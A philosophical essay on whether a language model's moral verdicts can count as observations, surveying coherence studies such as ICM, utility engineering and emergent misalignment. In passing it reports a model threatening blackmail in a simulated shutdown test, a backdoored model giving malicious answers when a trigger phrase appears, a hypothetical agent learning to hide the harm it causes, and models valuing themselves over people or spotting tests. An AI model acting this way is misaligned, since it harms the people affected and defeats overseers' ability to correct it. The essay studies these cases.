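Negating every belief in a coherent set destroys much of the support between them, but swapping "better" and "worse" in every comparison doesn't. If telling the truth is better than silence and silence is better than lying, then telling the truth is better than lying. The inference is still valid with "worse" in place of "better". The principle that actions are better the more suffering they cause explains the reversed verdicts as well as the opposite principle explains the original ones.

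If the training succeeds, the reversed copy's verdicts are as immediate and unchosen as the original's, and can also contradict a stated principle. They respond to the same features, since the copy has to detect suffering to favour it. Each copy might agree with its own marks in 95 per cent of new cases. If the raters were right 80 per cent of the time, and the copies depart from their marks independently of the raters' mistakes, the original is right in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77 per cent of cases and the reversed copy in 23 per cent. If the raters were right only 20 per cent of the time, the original is right in 23 per cent of cases and the reversed copy in 77 per cent.

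If the reversed copy calls cruelty better, recommends it and praises those who practise it, then it is using "better" much as we do and disagreeing with us. It could even explain our opinion away as a product of evolution. We should conclude that it has merely learned to use "better" to mean "worse" if it calls cruelty better but helps people to avoid it.

The reversed copy shows that being spontaneous and coherent isn't enough to make a verdict an observation. It doesn't show that the original is isolated, any more than a thermometer with its scale upside down shows that other thermometers don't work. The accuracy of the raters favours the original, but nobody can establish that accuracy by examining either copy.

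### A child in a corrupt society

A society could try to do the same to a child by praising her for cruelty and scolding her for kindness. If it succeeded, her judgments would be spontaneous, coherent and wrong. In that respect the case applies to people as much as to models.

But the society would find it harder to succeed. Railton reports that three- and four-year-olds in many cultures distinguish moral rules from mere conventions, and resist hurting someone even when an adult's new rule would allow it. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse meat because they don't want animals to suffer. Teachers don't control a child's own pain or her concern at other people's, and both are inputs to her moral views. Developers control far more of what goes into a model. But human writing contains so many accounts of suffering that switching the later comparisons might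 not erase the influence of those accounts.

These inputs protect a child only partly. Railton thinks people learn prejudice from an unrepresentative sample of experience, and children from a despised group often absorb the prejudice against their own group. Wider experience can undo prejudice. He cites the rapid change in attitudes to homosexuality once people knew they had gay colleagues and friends. This works best where prejudice depends on false beliefs about what people are like, and Tomas has none about the people downstream.

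A sceptic can also ask why a child's sympathy should point towards the moral facts. Evolution gave her that sympathy, but it might instead have given her ancestors a taste for other people's distress. So a child has some protection against a corrupt society only if what evolution gave her was roughly right.

### Principles, text and consequences

Two other kinds of AI system help to show what a language model has and lacks. One derives every verdict from principles its designers wrote. The other is an agent that acts, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour.

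| Condition | System that applies principles | Language model | Agent that learns from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not inferred | Fails | Immediate verdicts may pass | Learned reactions may pass |
| Not chosen | Designers chose the principles | Developers chose what to reward | Designers chose the reward, but not the results |
| Can contradict stated principles | Fails | Passes | Passes, if it states any |
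| Arises from relevant features | Only those in the principles | Uncertain | Only those that affect its reward |
| Reason to think it reliable | As good as the case for the principles | As good as the human judgments behind it | Good for predictions, not for moral verdicts |

If designers gave the first kind of system Petra's act utilitarianism, its verdict would always be that the magistrate should frame the drifter, and nothing in the system could count against that verdict. Railton adds that nobody knows which principles to write in, and that applying even good ones takes judgment.

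The learning agent has the most direct contact with the world, but this alone doesn't make it the best observer. Suppose the council puts one in charge of the sluice and rewards it for the crops it saves, minus a penalty for each complaint. It opens the sluice, receives complaints from downstream, and learns to open it only when the people there can't tell who is responsible. It has learned from real floods, but what it has learned is how to avoid complaints, because its reward penalized them.

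Railton hopes for agents that learn through long-term cooperation with people and give weight to other people's goals for their own sake. Cooperation would give such an agent a reason to care about anyone whose help it needed. The valley needs little help from the people downstream, so whether their goals counted would depend on the weight the agent's designers gave them.

### Reflective equilibrium as a method of training

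Brophy proposes that developers use wide reflective equilibrium to align AI systems, that is, to make them act on suitable values. He thinks current training already resembles this method. He matches the raw text of pretraining to people's initial moral judgments, the raters' comparisons to considered judgments, and the model's learned behaviour to moral principles. He treats the constitution, ethical theory and science as background theories.

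Brophy also sees an important difference, which is that constitutional AI, as he described it in 2025, changes the model's answers to fit the constitution without changing the constitution to fit judgments about cases. He wants revision to go both ways. Developers would draft principles with help from experts and the public, test them on cases, compare them with ethical theories and scientific findings, and revise whatever fitted worst. A score for incoherence could prompt them to review the constitution. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a more mathematical version of reflective equilibrium for language models and links it to greater accuracy.

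Two-way revision would let judgments about cases correct a constitution, as Petra's judgments corrected her utilitarianism. But most of the judgments correcting the constitution would be human. Brophy accepts that the designers, not the model, do the genuine reflecting. He also thinks a model's answers to new cases should sometimes lead developers to reconsider their principles, which would give those answers something like the role of observations.

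Developers would then need to know which answers to take seriously. Brophy discusses a 2025 safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, facing a simulated shutdown, sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair. The threats conflicted with the principles its developers had trained it on, but it would be absurd to treat them as evidence that blackmail is acceptable. If a model instead objected that one of its principles was unfair to disabled people, the developers might well decide that the principle was wrong. They would use their own judgments about blackmail and fairness to tell the two cases apart. The model's answer would have drawn their attention to a case they had overlooked, but they would still have to judge that case themselves.

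## What experiments show about coherence and accuracy in AI systems

If a model produces a condemnation of the council in one conversation and a defense of it in the next, without new information, its developers can't treat both answers as evidence. They would first want to know how often this happens. If it is rare, they could ask whether making the model's answers more coherent would also make them more accurate.

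### Whether models contradict themselves

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three fairly small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) moral questions about four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three questions about duty, three about consequences and three about character. With help from another AI system, they translated the answers into formal logic and looked for conflicts between answers to questions of the same type.

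Contradictions were most frequent for the questions about duty in the dementia case, where seven of the nine pairs of answers (three per model) conflicted, or 78 per cent. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent, and two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and type of question produced no conflicts.

Some of the conflicts are slight. In one answer, Llama said that whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences. In another, it said that this depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term effects. The researchers count these as inconsistent because one answer describes what the decision rests on and the other states an obligation, but most people would consider them two versions of the same view. The questions are also worded to favor different answers. In one, the lie is described as a violation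 of a universal duty, and in the next, telling the truth is described as "rigid adherence to a rule". A model that tends to agree with the questioner would therefore contradict itself. That would be a serious fault in an observer, but today's leading models are far more capable than these three and may not share it.

### Consistent rankings of lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models a simpler task and found much more consistency. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would predict the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

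Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

Such numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular.

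The content of the models' preferences was less reassuring. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Ines would reject the first ranking because suffering feels the same in both countries. Tomas would reject it too, because he thinks people owe special help only to their own community, and GPT-4o does not belong to one in Japan. So a very consistent ranking can include valuations that neither of their codes permits.

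But consistency is only part of coherence as Sayre-McCord describes it. A ranking can be free of cycles even if nothing in it explains anything else. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the utility of *N* lives often closely fitted a curve of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. On that curve, going from one million lives to two million adds as much utility as going from one life to two. It is hard to think of a moral principle that would explain this.

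The researchers also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which can hide instability. Suppose a model always picks *x* when *x* comes first, but only 20 per cent of the time when it comes second. On average it picks *x* 60 per cent of the time, which looks like a mild preference, even though reversing the order would change its answer four times out of five. According to *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that models' answers to questions about cultural values were unstable.

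Later work casts doubt on how much such rankings reveal. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a given person would pay for various things. If the person would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a clock, she should pay 10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' answers did not fit any single set of utilities. The models were judging somebody else's tastes, so the results bear only indirectly on their moral consistency.

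*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers offered models outcomes they had ranked highly. None of the models reliably did better work in return, although other cues did affect the quality of their work. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the preferences that models state with the ones implied by their choices when outcomes are uncertain. The implied preferences predicted the models' later actions substantially better. A model's verdict can be good evidence even if it doesn't motivate the model. But if a model's statements and choices imply different rankings, anyone using them as evidence has to decide which to treat as its moral observations.

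### An algorithm that maximises coherence

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested whether coherence could take the place of human guidance. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a large set of statements as true or false without seeing any correct answers. It looks for the labels with the highest score on

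*U* = α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions).

The first term is high when the model could easily guess any one label from all the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum true. The number α sets the balance between them. There are far too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the algorithm searches:

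1. It labels a few statements at random, usually eight.
2. It picks another statement and gives it whichever label the model finds most probable in light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it changes them to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on.

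The algorithm can return to a statement and relabel it, so a bad start does only moderate damage.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with a moral example. The model must label the statements "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", along with the reverse of each, as true or false. To avoid contradiction, it must label exactly one statement in each pair true. It can do this by favouring honesty and correct code or by favouring lying and hacking, so both labelings are consistent, as in the thought experiment with reversed comparisons. The algorithm chooses the first because the pretrained model assigns it a higher probability. Coherence helps to group honesty with correct code, but the model favours that group because of the human writing it was trained on.

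The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with models trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
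| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

These experiments used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The researchers also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

One of their control experiments is encouraging for coherentists. They made a second set of labels that was exactly as accurate as ICM's but had its errors scattered at random, and models that learned from it did worse. So coherence helped even when it didn't make the labels more accurate. This is probably because a coherent set makes it clearer what idea the labels follow, so a model can apply that idea to new cases. That is valuable when the idea is roughly right, but Tomas's pupils would also find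 his code easier to apply to new cases than a jumble of verdicts.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the algorithm was bound to fail. They labelled whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model has no tendency to rate poems that mention the sun more highly. The calculation about witnesses would predict this, since agreement adds no support when the individual judgements carry no evidence.

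### Doubts about the results

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the official ICM code on the task about helpful replies. Label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the algorithm had finished 256 examples, and someone without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop it.

They also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well as correct labels on two of the tasks. For the helpful replies, showing the model examples with random labels worked about as well as showing it correctly labeled ones, so success on that task is weak evidence about coherence. For the misconceptions, the consistency check used information about which answers really had the same label, which may have leaked some of the correct answers. If one answer to a question was obviously false, the check could force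 the right labels onto others that the model was unsure about.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods related to ICM on harder tasks. It did not test ICM itself, but one of the methods labels about as accurately as ICM with less computation. In one test, a model had to judge whether political claims were factually correct. Nearly all the methods instead sorted the claims mainly by whether they leaned left or right. Political leaning was evidently more salient to the model than truth, and sorting claims that way is also coherent.

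In another test, they mixed maths solutions with political statements about what ought to be done. They thought a good method should be confident about the maths and give the political statements middling scores. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths, so 50 per cent would mean it was equally decisive about both. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task itself reached 60 per cent. Even a moral realist, who thinks some statements about what ought to be done are true, would hardly expect the disputed ones to be as easy to judge as school arithmetic.

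### Coherent labels for opposing sides

Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to find the most coherent set of opinions for a group, such as Republicans, Democrats or people in Nigeria. They then gave the model these opinions as examples and tested whether it could predict the group's answers to other survey questions.

Llama-3.1-70B predicted the answers of American political groups about as accurately from ICM's examples (81.9 per cent) as from the groups' real answers (81.0 per cent). For 13 countries, the figures were 71.7 and 71.2 per cent. When the examples were equally accurate but less coherent, its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower on both surveys.

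A moral realist would see the alternative systems objection in these results, because one algorithm, running on one model, produced coherent opinions for groups that disagree with each other. It could presumably do the same for Ines and Tomas. Mahbub and colleagues take the results to support reflective equilibrium. But the prompt determined whose values the model would make coherent, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted that group's opinions, with no measure of whether the group was right.

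Using coherence alone gave poor accuracy for Nigeria, perhaps because the model was trained on too little Nigerian writing. The researchers then fixed the correct answers to four questions on which the algorithm was uncertain and reran it to label the rest. Its accuracy on new questions rose by more than thirty points, to 70 per cent, while the coherence of its labels fell. The four answers did what BonJour wanted observations to do, since they came from outside the system and forced it to change, but no survey can supply correct answers to moral questions.

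### What the theorem guarantees

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* explains mathematically why methods like ICM might work. Suppose a model answers a long list of questions. The coherence of a complete set of answers, written χ, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the pretrained model assigns to the whole set, with each answer conditional on the earlier ones. A set with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a coherence of −10, and more coherent sets have values closer to zero.

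The theory assumes that someone knows the correct answers to *N* of the questions, chosen at random. The method picks the set that does best on those *N* questions after a penalty for incoherence. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on the whole list is then at least

1 − √[(2*G* + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / *N*], where *G* = −2χ* + 1.44

and χ* is the coherence of the correct answers. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. If χ* is −20, the method is guaranteed to get at least 70 per cent right. If χ* is −200, the guarantee falls to 10 per cent.

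So the guarantee is useful only if the truth is coherent by the model's standards. The correct moral answers could have a very low χ* if Ross was right that no deeper principle unifies the basic duties, and if the model can't easily predict their exceptions and conflicts.

The main theorem is about which probabilities to use for the penalty. Let *P* be the probabilities that define coherence, *Q* the distribution that the correct answers come from, and *L* = log₂(1/δ). Leaving out a term that becomes negligible, the theorem says that with probability 1 − δ

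accuracy ≥ (average accuracy of answers drawn from *Q*) − √(2*L*/*N*) + √(2/(*NL*)) × [H(*Q*) − KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)].

H(*Q*) measures how spread out *Q* is, and KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) measures how badly *P* approximates *Q*. Only the second depends on *P*, so the guarantee is best when *P* is as close to *Q* as possible. A pretrained model has learned from more examples than anything else available, so its probabilities are the natural choice for *P*.

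The theorem has several limits, most of which the paper states. It applies when δ is extremely small, so it concerns the worst outcomes and not typical ones. The quantity maximised is a lower bound, so a method with a lower guarantee might still do better in practice. Treating the penalty as a measure of coherence assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which is only roughly true of real models. The claim that a model can do as well by maximising coherence alone, without checking any known answers, is a conjecture.

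In ethics, how the guarantee applies depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the correct answers are the ones people would give, a pretrained model is a good approximation, but the guarantee covers only agreement with people's opinions. If the correct answers are the moral facts, the guarantee requires that someone already know *N* of them and that human writing be a good guide to the rest. A sceptic about considered judgments would deny that either condition is met.

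The paper considers the worry that a model might settle on coherent but false answers. It argues that what the model learned in pretraining rules out most of these, and that wrong ideologies have historically proved incoherent with "new, incoming observations". Its example is the defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a moral principle, not an observation, and slaveholders could restore coherence by denying that it covered the people they enslaved. For a model trained only on their writings, abolition might have been the less coherent view. The paper leaves open whether its method would always identify a single best equilibrium.

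Most of its experiments are on mathematics. A model with one billion parameters correctly answered about 25 per cent of a set of school maths problems at the start and 36 per cent after 40 rounds of making its answers more coherent. Individual runs peaked at 46 per cent on average, usually around the twentieth round. Some of the later decline must be noise, since chance inflates the best score out of 40 rounds, but the researchers also suspect that too much pressure for coherence does harm.

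Another experiment used a very small model to judge solutions by GPT-5, including both honest ones and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. The small model rated the deceptive solutions higher when it judged them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how well solutions to related problems fitted together. A deceptive proof has to leave out true statements that would reveal its error, and those statements keep appearing in the solutions to related problems. A false moral code may not conflict with other truths in this way. Tomas can accept every fact about the flood and the people downstream without finding anything that reveals an error in his code.

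### Testing accuracy without an answer key

Researchers had the answers to the maths problems, so they could confirm that ICM worked on them. For the helpful and harmless replies, which come closest to ethics, they counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the majority of four people. A model that understood harm better than those people would have been marked wrong wherever it disagreed with the majority.

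The blog posts show how misleading it can be to score a model by its agreement with human raters. The raters guessed correctly only 60 per cent of the time, while the model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose nobody had known who wrote the posts and the researchers had scored the model this way. If the model's mistakes were independent of the raters', the two would have agreed in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 per cent of cases, and the model would have looked barely better than a coin toss. When a model disagrees with most people about a moral question, such as whether the council may open the sluice, researchers have no equivalent of the author's identity to check its answer against.

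Shulman proposed choosing methods by their results on questions with checkable answers and then trusting them on moral questions. This calls for caution, because Canavan and colleagues found that methods that did well on standard tests did much worse when something was more salient than truth. The most salient thing about a moral statement might be that respectable people say it, or that one political party does. A method that tracked this could produce very coherent moral labels, and nobody would have correct answers to check them against.

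*The Counterexample Game* (2026) tests a method closer to the way philosophers work. A model proposes a definition, such as what it is to forgive someone or to be an expert, then repeatedly looks for a counterexample and repairs the definition. This resembles Petra's revision of her utilitarianism, except that the model supplies both the theory and the objections. The definitions did not steadily improve. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, was added and dropped about four times in each run. Perhaps more capable models will do better. But the experiment suggests that responding to each conflict as it arises doesn't guarantee progress, even when every step looks reasonable.

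### How easily training changes the verdicts

The sceptic worries that people would have made different judgments if they had been brought up differently. With an AI model, researchers can change the training and see whether its judgments change.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant provides code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the examples discussed morality. When the researchers asked the trained model unrelated questions, its answers sometimes included malicious advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's.

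The model hadn't learned any new fact about whether enslaving people is wrong, so its new answers can't be a response to one. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its malicious answers to other questions then appeared mainly when the phrase was present, so its moral verdicts depended partly on a phrase that had nothing to do with morality.

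But the change was not arbitrary. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. So the model seems to have responded to the deception and not just to the flaws in the code. Railton suggested that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, and the model may have generalised in a similar way, from secretly harming a user to being the kind of character who would. If so, its moral verdicts are connected, as a coherentist would want, and the connections that allowed a narrow change to spread could presumably spread a correction too.

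Developers can also change a model's values deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, and the new preferences carried over to cases outside the training. They also found that larger models gave low rankings to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences. A person who dislikes losing her values can resist attempts to change them, but nothing in these experiments suggests that this preference protected the models' values from retraining.

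Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so their verdicts in experiments may differ from those they would give real users.
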